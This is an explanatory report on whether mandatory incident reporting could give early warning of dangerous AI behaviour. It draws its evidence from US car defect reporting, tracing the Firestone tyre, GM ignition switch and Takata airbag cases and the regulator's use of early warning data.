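# Can Mandatory Incident Reporting Detect Dangerous AI Behavior Early? Evidence from Car Defect Reporting

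## How early warning reporting is meant to work

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty on companies to tell a regulator when their products cause harm or behave dangerously. Airlines, drug makers and carmakers have long had such duties, and governments have begun to extend them to artificial intelligence. A California law, for example, requires companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain dangerous events to the state. The reasoning is similar in every field. A single driver or hospital sees only one odd event, but an office that collects reports from everywhere may notice that several events are related before the danger has done much harm.

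Cars offer useful evidence because US law already requires reporting meant to catch defects early. Since 2003, large vehicle makers have had to send regular early warning reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The reports cover claims, complaints, repairs and other problems that may point to a defect. There are now more than twenty years of these reports, along with audits and congressional inquiries into how the regulator used them.

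In US vehicle law, a defect is a flaw in a vehicle's performance, construction, parts or materials. A maker that finds a safety defect must conduct a recall, which means notifying NHTSA and the owners and fixing the defect. NHTSA can also require a recall based on its own investigation, according to *NHTSA's Oversight of Vehicle Safety Defects and Highway Safety Grants* (Comé, 2014), a statement to the Senate from the auditors of the US Department of Transportation (DOT). An incident is an event in which a product caused harm or behaved dangerously. A near miss is a dangerous event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an engine cutting out on an empty road. Near misses matter a great deal for early warning because they can happen before anyone is hurt. Staff at the Volpe Center, the DOT's research centre, noted in *Preventing Accidents* (2005) that "close calls" often precede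 accidents, and described a confidential scheme for railway workers to report them.

A warning has to pass through five steps:

1. Someone notices an event. A driver, a mechanic or an insurer's claims clerk sees that something went wrong and that the vehicle may be at fault.
2. Someone reports it. The driver complains or the mechanic writes to the maker, and the maker passes the matter on to the regulator.
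3. Someone classifies it, usually by choosing a code for the part that failed.
4. An analyst recognises it as part of a pattern: more events than chance would produce, in one model or from one cause.
5. The regulator or the maker acts, by investigating and, if there is a defect, recalling the vehicles.

A failure at any of the five steps can lose the warning. If each step worked four times out of five and failures were independent, an event would get through all five only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Most real defects produce many events, so a regulator can still detect one even if some drivers never complain or some clerks pick the wrong code. But the regulator gets far fewer chances to spot the pattern, and the reports protect nobody if it spots the pattern and does nothing.

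### Ford, Firestone and the TREAD Act

Congress created early warning reporting after a warning about defective Firestone tyres was missed. From 1990 Firestone made tyres for the Ford Explorer, a popular sport-utility vehicle. On some of them the tread and outer steel belt peeled away from the inner belt, and drivers lost control, often rolling over. NHTSA linked 174 deaths in the United States to defective Firestone tyres on Explorers, according to the Volpe Center. Firestone announced a recall in August 2000. Members of Congress put its size at 6.5 million tyres, while the Volpe Center put it at nearly 15 million. The higher figure seems to include every such tyre Firestone had made, rather than only those still on the road.

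Firestone had the evidence years earlier. At a hearing in September 2000, Billy Tauzin, who chaired a subcommittee of the House Committee on Commerce, described what investigators had found (House Committee on Commerce, 2001). Claims against Firestone for injury and damage had risen from 16 in 1992 to hundreds a year by the late 1990s. There were about 1,800 in all, and more than 1,400 of them involved Explorers. One tyre size made up 6 per cent of production but 36 per cent of the tread separations in 1999. One factory, at Decatur, Illinois, made 17 or 18 per cent of the tyres but accounted for 57 per cent of that year's separations. Anyone who compared the claims with the production numbers could have seen that something was wrong.

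It seems that nobody at Firestone did. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), company officials said the evidence was in financial reports on lawsuits and claims, which Firestone's engineers did not routinely study. Ford's staff found the trend when they analysed those reports in July 2000. Firestone had sent none of this to NHTSA, and NHTSA had not asked for it. Ford dealers in Saudi Arabia had also complained about tyre failures since mid-1997, and Ford eventually replaced tens of thousands of tyres there. A 1999 memo recorded that Firestone's lawyers had reservations about notifying Saudi customers, partly because they thought the company would then have to inform the DOT, since it sold the same product in the United States.

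The regulator, NHTSA, also received a warning in 1998, two years before the recall. It came from Samuel Boyden, an associate research administrator at State Farm, the largest American car insurer. House investigators found his July 1998 e-mail in NHTSA's files. It described 21 tyre failures, 14 of them on Explorers, and NHTSA apparently never replied. By Tauzin's account, Boyden telephoned in 1999 to report 10 more failures from 1998, and again to report 35 from 1999, bringing the total to 66.

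State Farm's spokesman, Steve Vogel, confirmed at the time that the company had e-mailed NHTSA in July 1998 and telephoned it in the middle of 1999 (Insurance Journal, 2000). Tauzin said the e-mail urged NHTSA to act, but Vogel said only that it alerted the agency to a growing number of claims. Vogel also denied that State Farm had warned Firestone about the trend, saying it had only asked for its money back where the tyres were at fault.

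An investigation broadcast by the Houston television station KHOU in February 2000 finally led to a recall. Viewers telephoned NHTSA with their own cases, and the agency opened a formal investigation in May. The recall followed three months later. The years of delay came before anyone recognised the pattern, and the process moved fairly quickly after that.

NHTSA maintained that it had not had enough information to open an investigation sooner. Representative Edward Markey noted that Congress had cut the agency's funding by a third since 1980, and asked whether more staff would have noticed the problem earlier. Boyden's unanswered e-mail fits Markey's view at least as well as NHTSA's, because the information was there and nobody followed it up. The early warning provisions nevertheless treated the problem as a shortage of data. Until then NHTSA had relied mainly on owner complaints and the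 repair bulletins that makers send to dealers. According to the agency in the Federal Register (2009), Congress concluded that NHTSA lacked access to data that might give an earlier warning.

The result was the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law on 1 November 2000, eight weeks after the hearing. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), the rule implementing the Act's provisions, reproduces the statute's text. The Act requires NHTSA to collect data on claims for deaths and serious injuries, and statistics on property damage. It also lets the agency demand any other information that "may assist in the identification of defects", and most of what makers now send falls under this power. NHTSA may not impose an undue burden, and in judging this it must weigh the makers' costs against its own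 ability to make meaningful use of the data. To address the Saudi episode, the Act also requires makers to tell NHTSA about a safety recall in a foreign country within five days of deciding on it, if they sell the same or a substantially similar vehicle in the United States.

### What carmakers report

The detailed duties are in Part 579 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They first applied to the quarter that began on 1 April 2003. NHTSA also required manufacturers to send one-time counts of warranty claims and field reports for each quarter of the previous three years, to give its analysts a baseline.

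A maker of cars and other light vehicles must file full reports if it produces, imports or sells at least 5,000 of them a year in the United States. Until 2009 the threshold was 500. NHTSA raised it because none of the small makers' reports had prompted an investigation that led to a recall. Companies below the threshold report only deaths.

Makers mostly report counts. Each quarter, they state how many warranty claims, consumer complaints, property damage claims and field reports they received for each model and model year, sorted into about two dozen broad categories such as steering or air bags. A warranty claim is a repair that the maker paid for under its guarantee. A field report is a document sent to the maker by its staff, dealers or others about a problem with a particular vehicle in use. Makers must also report how many vehicles they built, so that analysts can calculate rates.

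Makers file a separate record of each incident involving death or injury. It gives the model, the vehicle identification number (VIN, the unique code on every vehicle), the date and place, the number of people killed or hurt, the parts allegedly to blame, and whether there was a fire or rollover. Makers must report every death or injury in the United States for which someone has made a claim against the company, and others they learn of through a notice blaming a possible defect. They must also report claims over deaths abroad in vehicles substantially similar to those on the US market. They also submit copies of field reports that involve the listed parts, a fire or a rollover, except those from dealers.

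The volumes are large. These are the figures that NHTSA gave in the Federal Register for light vehicles in the third quarter of 2008, when the reports covered 168 million vehicles:

| What the maker reports | Form | Third quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty claims | Count | 10.2 million |
| Consumer complaints | Count | 770,000 |
| Field reports | Count of all | 390,000 |
| Field reports not from dealers | Copies | about 20,000 |
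| Property damage claims | Count | 2,700 |
| Deaths and injuries | One record per incident | about 1,200 |

The 2002 rule gave manufacturers 30 days after the end of each quarter to report. NHTSA later extended this to 60 days, with another 15 for copies of field reports. The calendar on NHTSA's guidance page, *Early Warning Reporting*, lists deadlines of 2 December for the July to September 2026 counts and 16 December for the copies. A complaint that a driver makes on 1 July can therefore take five months to reach the regulator, even as part of a total, which limits how early anyone can detect a defect.

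The duty also covers only vehicles from the current model year and the nine before it. When NHTSA wrote the rule, this limit matched the ten years in which owners could get a free recall repair. Congress extended the repair period to 15 years in 2015, but the reporting limit did not change, so a maker may have to repair a car for free after it no longer has to report that car's problems. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a study ordered by Congress, noted a growing number of recalls of products more than ten years old, several of them for air bag inflators.

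Other gaps come from the rule's definitions. The largest is the exemption for dealers' field reports. NHTSA receives counts of these reports but not the reports themselves, although most owners would take a faulty car to a dealer. Makers may also withhold documents covered by lawyer-client privilege, and since 2007 they have not had to send product evaluation reports. They do not have to report an event outside the listed categories unless it involves a claim of death or injury. They also do not have to disclose that their own engineers are studying a possible defect.

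### Counts and traceable documents

The most important distinction in the design is between counts and documents. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) explains that staff can trace a document to a specific vehicle or incident, but must ask the maker for more information to trace a count. If a maker reports 60 warranty claims in the electrical category for one model, up from 20 the quarter before, an analyst cannot tell whether 60 engines stalled in traffic or 60 radios stopped working. A field report on one of those cars would include the VIN, the complaint, and perhaps the mechanic's finding on the cause.

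A count can therefore suggest a defect but not confirm one, and its value depends on staff asking the manufacturer for the underlying documents. NHTSA staff made about 23 such requests a year from 2006 to 2009, but an average of only four a year from 2010 to 2014. They told the auditors that their workload had grown.

According to the 2008 figures, NHTSA received copies of about 20,000 of the 390,000 field reports, or one in twenty. It received only totals for the 10 million warranty claims, which include the cheap early repairs made before anyone is hurt. Only deaths and injuries had a separate record for every event. This is awkward for an early warning system, because the most detailed data is about harm that has already happened.

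### How much the reports have helped

NHTSA's own best figures come from 2009, when it wrote in the Federal Register that the data on light vehicles had "assisted or prompted" 80 investigations since reporting began. These had led to 35 recalls of more than 18 million vehicles, an average of about half a million per recall. NHTSA did not separate the investigations that the data prompted from those that the data only assisted, some of which it might have opened anyway because of owners' complaints. It also did not indicate how much sooner the recalls came. For comparison, light-vehicle makers carried out 646 recalls between January 2003 and January 2008.

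The clearest of a few individual cases is from 2004 and involves the same tyre company. NHTSA's analysts used the database that the Volpe Center had built for the reports to identify a trend in 16-inch tyres on Ford Excursions of model years 2000 to 2003, and Bridgestone/Firestone recalled about 300,000 of them. The Volpe Center cites this as proof of the system's value, but it had an interest in saying so, and by then five people had died and 20 had been injured. Still, that was far fewer than the 174 deaths in the earlier case, and no television report had prompted the action.

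A recall prompted by early warning data can still come late. *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows*, by the product safety consulting firm Safety Research & Strategies, attributes a second Bridgestone/Firestone recall to early warning data. The recall covered 250,000 tyres made at a factory in Japan between 1998 and 2002, and the manufacturer estimated that 27,000 were still in service. If that estimate was right, about nine in ten were already out of use.

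The evidence has steadily shifted towards documents, rather than counts, as the most useful part of the data. NHTSA began reviewing the system in 2006 with the Volpe Center's help. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the Center's January 2008 report identified non-dealer field reports as the most important part, because they can give a specific technical reason for opening an investigation. In 2009 NHTSA still ranked the counts alongside those field reports as the data that had most often been useful. By 2015 the heads of its investigating divisions were telling the auditors that the counts were of little use, because makers put similar events in different categories.

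NHTSA came to share that view in its 2023 study. It listed death and injury claims and copies of field reports among the most effective parts of the system. It listed counts of complaints and field reports as the least effective, and said they were also costly for manufacturers to compile. NHTSA concluded that records of individual incidents are most likely to reveal the early signs of a defect.

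The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, argued that NHTSA paid little or no attention to death and injury reports when deciding what to investigate, and that the records had too little detail to help much even if it had. They give the part involved but not how it failed, so an air bag that never inflated looks the same as one that went off without a crash. NHTSA, by contrast, praised the same data nine years later. This may be partly because its practice had changed. After the General Motors ignition switch recalls of 2014, the agency began having staff review each record and score the problem by severity and frequency.

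Safety Research & Strategies' *Elective Warning Reports Redux* used the data to examine Mercedes-Benz. The carmaker's death and injury claims averaged about 30 a year from 2003 to 2011, then rose to 78 in 2012 and 175 in 2013. The firm found that as many as 69 of the records from those two years named the seat, the electrical system or fire, which matched owners' complaints about seat heaters burning through the upholstery. NHTSA had closed a short investigation of the heaters in 2008, and no recall had followed. These records only partly support the firm's conclusion that the regulator ignored a clear signal, because they explain about a third of the increase and the firm did not account for the rest. Still, the case shows that an outsider could find a jump worth asking about in the public data.

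Outsiders could not see any of the reports for the first five years. NHTSA began publishing them in September 2008, after lawsuits by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The group's president, Claybrook (2008), complained in *Federal Government's Release of Early Warning Data on Autos* that the agency was still holding some back. The agency's spokesman had argued that releasing everything would have a "chilling effect".

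The 2023 study proposed 24 changes. NHTSA wanted to receive dealers' field reports and property damage claims as individual records, and counts only for warranty claims. It also wanted death, injury and damage data every month instead of every quarter, reports on vehicles up to 15 years old, and a list every two months of the safety problems that makers were evaluating internally. The agency estimated that even with these changes, individual records would cover less than 10 per cent of the complaints, repairs and field reports that makers hold.

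The agency said it expected to propose the changes as new rules, but according to its 2026 calendar, it still has quarterly deadlines and still asks for copies of non-dealer field reports only. NHTSA (2026) removed some reporting duties in June, but only for obsolete reports on the phasing-in of equipment such as rear-view cameras, under a different part of the regulations.

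## The GM ignition switch: what the regulator was told and what it did

On 7 February 2014, General Motors (GM) told NHTSA that it was recalling about 619,000 small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was being driven. The agency had been receiving reports of the problem since 2003. In a 2015 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General reconstructed what information NHTSA received each year and what its staff did with it. The audit's timeline follows the defect from the first complaint to the recall.

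### How a knock to the key disabled the air bags

An ignition switch should stay in "run" until the driver turns the key. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related GM models, the key turned too easily. A driver's knee bumping the key ring or a jolt from the road could turn it, especially if the ring was heavy. The switch then moved to "accessory", which powers the radio with the engine off, or to "off".

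The engine stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The air bags could lose power too. According to the consent order between GM and NHTSA (2014), GM explained that the air bags might not inflate if the switch moved at the wrong moment relative to the start of crash sensing.

The defect therefore produced two kinds of reports that looked unrelated. Some drivers reported that their car stalled in traffic and then restarted, which is a near miss. Others reported crashes in which the air bags did not inflate. Anyone who read only the crash reports would naturally look for a fault in the air bags.

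### What arrived from 2003 to 2006

Between 2003 and 2013 GM sent NHTSA some 2,000 reports of deaths or injuries and copies of roughly 15,600 non-dealer field reports, all on models it later recalled. NHTSA also received 9,266 consumer complaints about these models. Most of these probably concerned faults other than the ignition switch, since any popular car generates reports of every kind. About 90 of GM's death and injury reports involved at least one death, compared with only three of the complaints. Bereaved families presumably claim against the manufacturer more often than they complain to the regulator. The early warning reports therefore gave NHTSA information about deaths that it would mostly have lacked otherwise.

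NHTSA received an exact description of the stalling fault in September 2003. The driver of a new Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour on a freeway. In 2004 the agency received three complaints that an Ion's air bags had not inflated in a frontal crash.

Reports on the Cobalt began with its first model year, 2005. In March 2005 GM sent NHTSA a field report from an employee whose Cobalt had stalled on a highway when their knee hit a leather key holder. In June an owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. A dealer's service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting her keychain with his knee, and the dealer had given her a GM bulletin on the problem. "Even with the slightest touch, the car will shut off while in motion," she wrote. By mid-2005, NHTSA had evidence that GM knew of the fault and had written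 to its dealers about it.

In July 2005 a Cobalt was in a fatal crash in Maryland, and its air bags did not inflate. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, in which a professional team studies one crash in detail, and the evidence showed that the ignition switch had been in "accessory". In April 2006 GM sent NHTSA its documents on the crash, including a letter from the lawyer for the victim's family, whose experts thought the air bags should have inflated.

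In October 2006 another Cobalt left the road in Wisconsin and hit trees, killing two of the three people inside. The state trooper who reconstructed the crash searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints of Cobalt ignitions turning off while the car was moving. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. In a report dated 14 February 2007, the trooper concluded that the key had probably slipped to "accessory" because it turned too easily, and that this had stopped the air bags from deploying.

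### One fault under five labels

None of the broad categories in the early warning reports is for the ignition switch. The auditors found these examples of how people filed accounts of the same fault:

| What NHTSA received | Who chose the category | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, September 2003: Ion shut off when a knee hit the keys | NHTSA's contractors | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
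| Field report, March 2005: Cobalt stalled when a knee hit the key holder | GM | Engine and engine cooling |
| Bulletin to dealers, uploaded February 2007: key can turn by accident | GM | Steering |
| Field report, May 2007: Pontiac Solstice turned off when a knee hit the key ring | GM | Electrical |
| Death and injury report: the Wisconsin crash | GM | None of the listed components |

The last entry is the hardest to defend, because the trooper's report named both the switch and the air bags. GM also listed the component as "Unknown" for a driver's death in 2010, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. In 2003, the contractors did not use the ignition switch code on NHTSA's own list, which shows that carelessness can do the same damage as a manufacturer's self-interest.

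### The alarm in 2007

Despite the muddled categories, an analyst at NHTSA found a trend in the data of Cobalt air bags failing to inflate, and submitted an early warning referral in March 2007. Staff met GM officials that month to discuss air bags and told them what the agency had found about the Maryland crash, according to a chronology by the Center for Auto Safety. The staff did not ask GM to follow up.

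Over the next three months NHTSA received two documents that could have explained the trend. The first, submitted on 25 April, was the Indiana University Transportation Research Center's *On-Site Air Bag Non-Deployment Investigation* (2007), an agency-commissioned study of the Wisconsin crash. It listed loss of power from a moving ignition switch among the possible reasons the air bags had failed, and included GM's bulletin to dealers as an attachment. NHTSA's crash investigators told the auditors that they had sent the study to the Office of Defects Investigation, the part of NHTSA that screens safety data, opens investigations and oversees recalls. That office said its staff had not reviewed it.

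The second document was the trooper's report. NHTSA had noticed the Wisconsin deaths in GM's early warning data for the last quarter of 2006 and asked GM for the underlying documents on 4 May. GM replied on 11 June, about eight months after the crash. In August a note in NHTSA's database recorded that GM's response contained "no defect allegations", that the driver had failed to control the car, and that nobody inside had worn a seat belt. An air bag investigator who reviewed the file in November noticed that the car's data recorder had shown the switch in "accessory", but blamed the long delay between the first and final impacts.

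Other staff still thought something was wrong. In September 2007 a screener proposed investigating air bag failures in 2005 and 2006 Cobalts and 2003 to 2005 Ions, attributing 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes to the problem. The chief of the division that screens complaints told colleagues that the pattern had first appeared in early 2005 and "does not exist in their peers", according to a House staff memo quoted in Safety Research & Strategies' *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"*. The proposal did not mention the switch as a cause, but its supporting papers included an interview with a car owner who referred to the crash study.

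The Defects Assessment Panel, a group of managers and staff who discuss which cases to investigate, considered the proposal on 15 November 2007, and the office declined it. Nobody wrote down why. Staff later gave the auditors two reasons:

- **Seat belts and off-road crashes.** The panel believed that the air bags had not inflated because the drivers were unbelted and the cars had left the road. Both were true of the Wisconsin crash, and GM does program air bags not to inflate when a car merely drives over rough ground. But staff told the auditors that this reasoning rested on a flawed understanding of air bag technology, and officials admitted that they had not been sure when these air bags should inflate.
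- **Comparison with similar cars.** The air bag investigator had calculated that owners of Cobalts and Ions complained about air bag failures at about the same rate as owners of comparable cars. This contradicted the division chief's view of the same models.

The comparison was reasonable, but it relied on complaints alone. In 2011 NHTSA analysed 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The 2005 to 2010 Cobalt ranked only 15th for consumer complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the makers' early warning reports. The auditors described these as numbers of incidents, so the Cobalt's popularity may have pushed it up the rankings. Popularity would have increased complaints too, however, so it cannot explain why the Cobalt ranked so much higher in the early warning reports. NHTSA did not open an investigation in 2011 either.

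The Center for Auto Safety counted 39 air bag investigations that NHTSA opened between January 2000 and June 2014. NHTSA opened 26 of them with fewer than ten complaints, and it knew of a death at the start of only three. One, in 2012, began with a single complaint of a cut ear. These figures leave out the proposals NHTSA turned down, so they don't show what evidence it usually required, but 4 deaths and 29 crashes would have been more than enough by the standard it sometimes applied.

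### Six more years

The panel asked for someone to monitor the cars for further air bag failures in on-road crashes, where air bags should inflate. NHTSA's Associate Administrator for Enforcement, who had missed the meeting, wanted to do more, writing that given the deaths, the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on". The screener who had written the proposal took on the monitoring but left NHTSA in 2008, and the division chief did not reassign the task.

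In April 2009 the same division chief asked for a special crash investigation of another fatal Cobalt crash, in Pennsylvania. Again the air bags had not inflated and the switch was in "accessory". Two staff members reviewed the findings in February 2010, and neither reported them. One said that screening for safety problems was not his job. The other did not remember the report, but said he would have noted only matters in his own area, engines and speed control, which would seem to include a stalling engine.

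That same month, new complaints led a screener to reconsider the 2007 proposal. The air bag investigator updated the comparison and found that the complaint rate was falling, so the screener dropped the idea.

In the second quarter of 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files. NHTSA's instructions listed seven acceptable formats, including the older .doc but not .docx, and the software staff used to choose which field reports to read could not process the new files. Nobody noticed until after the recall. The auditors later found 13 air bag reports on Cobalts from this period that may have involved the switch, and staff had read one of them. The format problem probably mattered less than the earlier failures, because NHTSA had by then held better documents for five years.

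Owners also sent 926 complaints about these models from 2013, when screeners first had to record their reasons, until the recall. The first screener passed on 27 of them, or 3 per cent, when the usual share was about 10 per cent. Eleven of these alleged that front air bags had failed to inflate. The next screeners closed all eleven with remarks such as "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard".

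The stalls alone could have justified a recall. The Center for Auto Safety listed 329 safety recalls for stalling between 1966 and 2013. Two of them, by Chrysler and Volkswagen in 2011, were for ignition keys that could slip from "run" to "accessory" on rough roads or when the driver touched the key. NHTSA was overseeing these recalls for almost the same fault while GM's cars remained unrecalled.

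NHTSA told the Senate that it had examined the available information several times and had not found enough evidence of a defect to open an investigation. That was accurate, but according to its own staff, nobody there discussed the ignition switch before February 2014, so those examinations never tested the right explanation. The Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which investigated the case, found that the agency had ample information by 2007 (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014). The majority blamed poor information sharing and staff who did not understand modern air bags.

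### What GM knew

GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told a Senate subcommittee that a single GM engineer had approved a switch far below the company's specification. GM's engineers knew from the start of production that the cars could stall while moving, but they did not consider this a safety problem. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key to "accessory" would disable the air bags, and the regulator separately made the same mistake.

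Because GM treated the stalls as a nuisance, it argued about whether a repair was worth the money. It closed one internal inquiry because no solution offered an "acceptable business case", according to the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Document Binder Index* (2014). In February 2005 GM sent dealers, but not owners, a notice that mentioned a possible "stall" and advised them to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). GM kept the word "stall" out of the later service bulletin, MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports. NHTSA received that later bulletin in 2007 under "steering".

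In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stiffer one without changing its part number. For years afterwards GM's investigators could not understand why crash data differed so sharply between cars built before and after the 2008 model year, since the switch was supposedly the same. The change may also have misled NHTSA. If the 2010 comparison of complaint rates included newer Cobalts, the better switch would have lowered the Cobalt's overall rate even though the older cars remained just as dangerous.

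GM staff began tracking Cobalt air bag failures in 2007. An electronic copy of the trooper's report was in the company's files that year, but none of the engineers investigating the switch recalled seeing it before 2014. GM's database made such documents hard to find. It used the same broad categories as the reports to NHTSA, and Valukas found that the fault could appear under at least five of them. Investigators also could not search for two words together, such as "stall" and "airbag".

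By 2011 GM staff knew there was a pattern and that the switch might be the cause, and the company's outside lawyers had warned that its delay might lead to punitive damages. The engineer then told investigators that he had never changed the switch. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer disproved this in 2013 by taking switches apart and comparing them. GM took another ten months to announce the recall.

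Early warning reports do not cover internal inquiries, so GM did not have to include most of this in its reports. But it had to notify NHTSA once it had found a safety defect, and it paid a $35 million penalty for doing so late. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) criticised Valukas for ignoring how GM had handled its early warning reports on deaths and injuries. This omission leaves a serious gap in the evidence for judging the reporting system. The auditors did not fill it, because they did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have.

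### How many people died

GM first said it knew of 13 deaths. The compensation fund it set up, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, received 4,343 claims and accepted 124 for deaths and 275 for injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015).

The best available count is 124 deaths, but it comes from a fund set up to pay claims. The fund did no technical evaluations, and another factor, such as drink-driving or not wearing a seat belt, may have played a part in 61 per cent of the claims it accepted, according to Autoblog (2015). The count may also be too low, because the fund could include only people whose families came forward.

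GM extended the recall twice within weeks, to other models and later model years. News reports put the total at 2.6 million cars. The auditors' figure was 8.7 million for the United States, which seems to include GM's later recalls of other models for similar faults.

### Which steps failed

The first two of the five steps mostly worked. Drivers, mechanics, a state trooper and GM employees noticed the fault, and many of their accounts reached NHTSA. The early warning system helped, because GM's report of the Wisconsin deaths led NHTSA to ask for the trooper's findings. But both steps were slow, and NHTSA never saw dealers' field reports, which might have revealed many more stalls.

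The third step, classification, failed repeatedly at both GM and NHTSA, which made the stalls hard to find by category. These failures do not explain the outcome, because staff looked at the trooper's report and missed its main point.

The fourth step, recognising the pattern, partly worked. Analysts picked out the air bag failures in 2007 and the Cobalt's high injury count in 2011, but nobody linked either to the stalls. The fifth step, acting, failed from November 2007 onward. NHTSA could have opened an investigation without knowing the cause, and doing so would have allowed it to demand GM's records. A chart that General Motors (2014) gave to Congress lists the dates of 23 crashes in which the air bags of a 2005 to 2007 Cobalt or its Pontiac twin, the G5, reportedly failed to inflate. Twelve happened after the panel met.

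## The Takata airbags: few ruptures and a wrong explanation

Drivers whose Cobalts stalled usually survived and could complain, but the air bag inflators made by Takata, a Japanese parts supplier, showed no sign of trouble until they exploded in a crash. By October 2015, fifteen years after production began, NHTSA knew of only 121 ruptures. It now lists about 67 million Takata air bags under recall in the United States.

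### How an inflator bursts

An airbag inflator is a steel canister containing a solid propellant. When sensors detect a crash, they ignite the propellant, which releases the gas that fills the cushion. In 2000 Takata began selling inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. According to a history of the case that NHTSA ordered Takata's American subsidiary to write (TK Holdings, 2016), this propellant was less toxic than earlier ones and produced more gas for its weight, so the inflators could be smaller and lighter.

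Takata pressed the propellant into wafers, which must be dense to burn at the right speed. Over years in a hot, humid climate, moisture seeps into the canister and, together with repeated heating and cooling, makes the wafers porous. A porous wafer breaks up when it ignites, so more of its surface burns at once and the pressure rises too fast. The canister can then burst and shoot metal fragments through the airbag at the driver or passenger. Takata later added a drying agent to some inflators, but the early ones had none.

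### From one anomaly to a recall of 3,940 cars

*Supplemental Statement for the Record* (Borris, 2015), written by NHTSA's acting head of enforcement, gives the agency's chronology. It begins in May 2004, when the driver's air bag of a 2002 Honda Accord ruptured in Alabama. Honda filed an early warning report on the injury, one of 245 death and injury reports that year, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. Because such records do not show how a part failed, this one would not have stood out from the others.

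Takata examined the case in 2005 using four photographs. In June one of its engineers noticed rust inside the canister but none on the broken edge, which suggested moisture had been there before the explosion. The engineer reasoned that damp propellant could crumble and burn too fast. This was close to the right mechanism, but the engineer assumed the water had been sealed in at the factory or had leaked through a bad seal. Too much propellant was another possible cause. Nobody had recovered the inflator for testing, and Takata and Honda treated the rupture as an anomaly.

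Three more Honda inflators ruptured between February and May 2007, in Arizona, Puerto Rico and South Carolina. Takata had made all three within about two weeks in the autumn of 2000, so it looked for a manufacturing problem in those weeks. It found two temporary procedures that could have exposed the propellant to damp air. It also tested 66 inflators recovered from cars for helium leaks, and all passed. Helium atoms are smaller than water molecules, so Takata concluded that no water could have entered after manufacture. Later research found that moisture could still get in slowly over several years, so much of what followed was based on a mistake.

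In November 2007 Honda asked how many more ruptures to expect if it did not recall the cars. Takata estimated three to five over the next eight years, assuming a constant failure rate, which does not suit a part that weakens with age. When Takata set off 19 inflators from the suspect batches in 2008, two ruptured.

A fourth inflator had ruptured in January 2008, in Texas according to TK Holdings and in California according to Borris. Takata had made it after one of the two suspect procedures had ended, which already cast doubt on the explanation. Honda nevertheless limited its first recall, on 11 November 2008, to 3,940 cars.

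### Five explanations in five years

Takata and Honda revised the explanation whenever a new case did not fit. The table draws on TK Holdings' history and on the recall sizes in *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures*, a timeline by House Democratic staff.

| Recall | Takata's explanation | Cars recalled in the US | What did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Damp air reached the propellant during a few weeks of production | 3,940 | Ruptures in Florida and Oklahoma in April and May 2009, outside the recall |
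| June 2009 | One machine, the Stokes press, made weak wafers until February 2001 | 440,000 | Later wafers from the same press were also below the specified density |
| February 2010 | All wafers from the Stokes press were suspect | 379,000 | A rupture in Florida in August 2011, in an inflator recorded as using another press |
| December 2011 | Factory records had confused the two presses | 273,000 | A rupture in Florida in August 2013, outside every recall |
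| April 2013 (passenger side) | Workers could switch off a safety check on the press, and left wafers out over weekends | 1.9 million, by five carmakers | Further ruptures in Florida and Puerto Rico, outside the recall |

Honda also recalled 833,277 cars in April 2011 to find about 2,400 spare inflators that it could not trace. By the end of that year, its recalls covered every driver's-side rupture then known in its American cars. The explanation therefore looked sound, but only because Takata had changed which inflators it considered defective each time one ruptured outside the suspect group. After an inflator ruptured in Saudi Arabia, Takata decided in 2012 that workers had overloaded it with propellant.

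NHTSA had an early chance to question all this. The first known death was that of a driver in Oklahoma in May 2009. Honda's repeated recalls made the agency suspicious, and in November 2009 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a maker has recalled the right vehicles in time. A month later another driver died, in Virginia. Takata told NHTSA that the wafer press was to blame, and Honda recalled every car with wafers from it. On 6 May 2010 the agency closed the inquiry. It found "insufficient information" to suggest that Honda had acted late, and no further vehicles to investigate.

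During the inquiry, NHTSA had asked Takata whether other customers had inflators like the recalled ones. Takata answered in February 2010 that none had the same or substantially similar inflators, because the housing was unique to Honda. It did disclose about 448 inflators of a related type in cars that another carmaker had exported to the United States, and said it was convinced they had no defect. That answer was defensible if the press was the cause. But the real cause was in the propellant, which other carmakers were also using, so the wrong explanation also determined which cars anyone thought to check.

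Like NHTSA, two outside firms that Takata hired, BakerRisk and the German research institute Fraunhofer, missed this. They reported in 2010 that the propellant was chemically stable, when in fact the wafers were failing physically. Fraunhofer did find that wafers from recalled inflators crushed under about 25 per cent less force than new ones, and attributed this to heat or humidity. Takata took the results as consistent with its own theory.

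### The complaints that reopened the case

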